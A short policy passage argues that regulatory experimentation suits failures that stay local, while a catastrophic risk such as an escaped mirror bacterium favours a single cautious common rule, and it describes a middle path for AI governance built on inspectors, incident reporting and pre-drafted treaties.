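The case against haste is strongest when failures stay local and people can repair them. If five cities try different rules for delivery robots, a bad rule may cause accidents in one city, but the others can avoid copying it. A uniform rule would bring little benefit and prevent the cities from learning from one another.

The same calculation supports early common limits when one failure would harm everyone permanently. If five independent rules each have a 50% chance of working, there is a 97% chance that at least one fails. When any failure could release a dangerous mirror bacterium, five separate rules are therefore riskier than one rule used everywhere, which has a 50% chance of failing. A uniform rule could still be the wrong one, so the calculation supports choosing the most cautious rule available rather than any rule that everyone will sign.

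Many AI rules fall between these cases. Governments could agree on a result, such as preventing a model from helping to make biological weapons, while developers tried different ways to achieve it. Winter and Bullock favour a middle path that keeps the government's options open. Training inspectors and agreeing on how to report incidents would fit that approach, because both would be useful under many later rules and easy to revise. They would be much less useful if governments then needed another eleven years to bring a treaty into force, so a text drafted in advance, or a promise to apply it provisionally, could matter even to people who want to wait.
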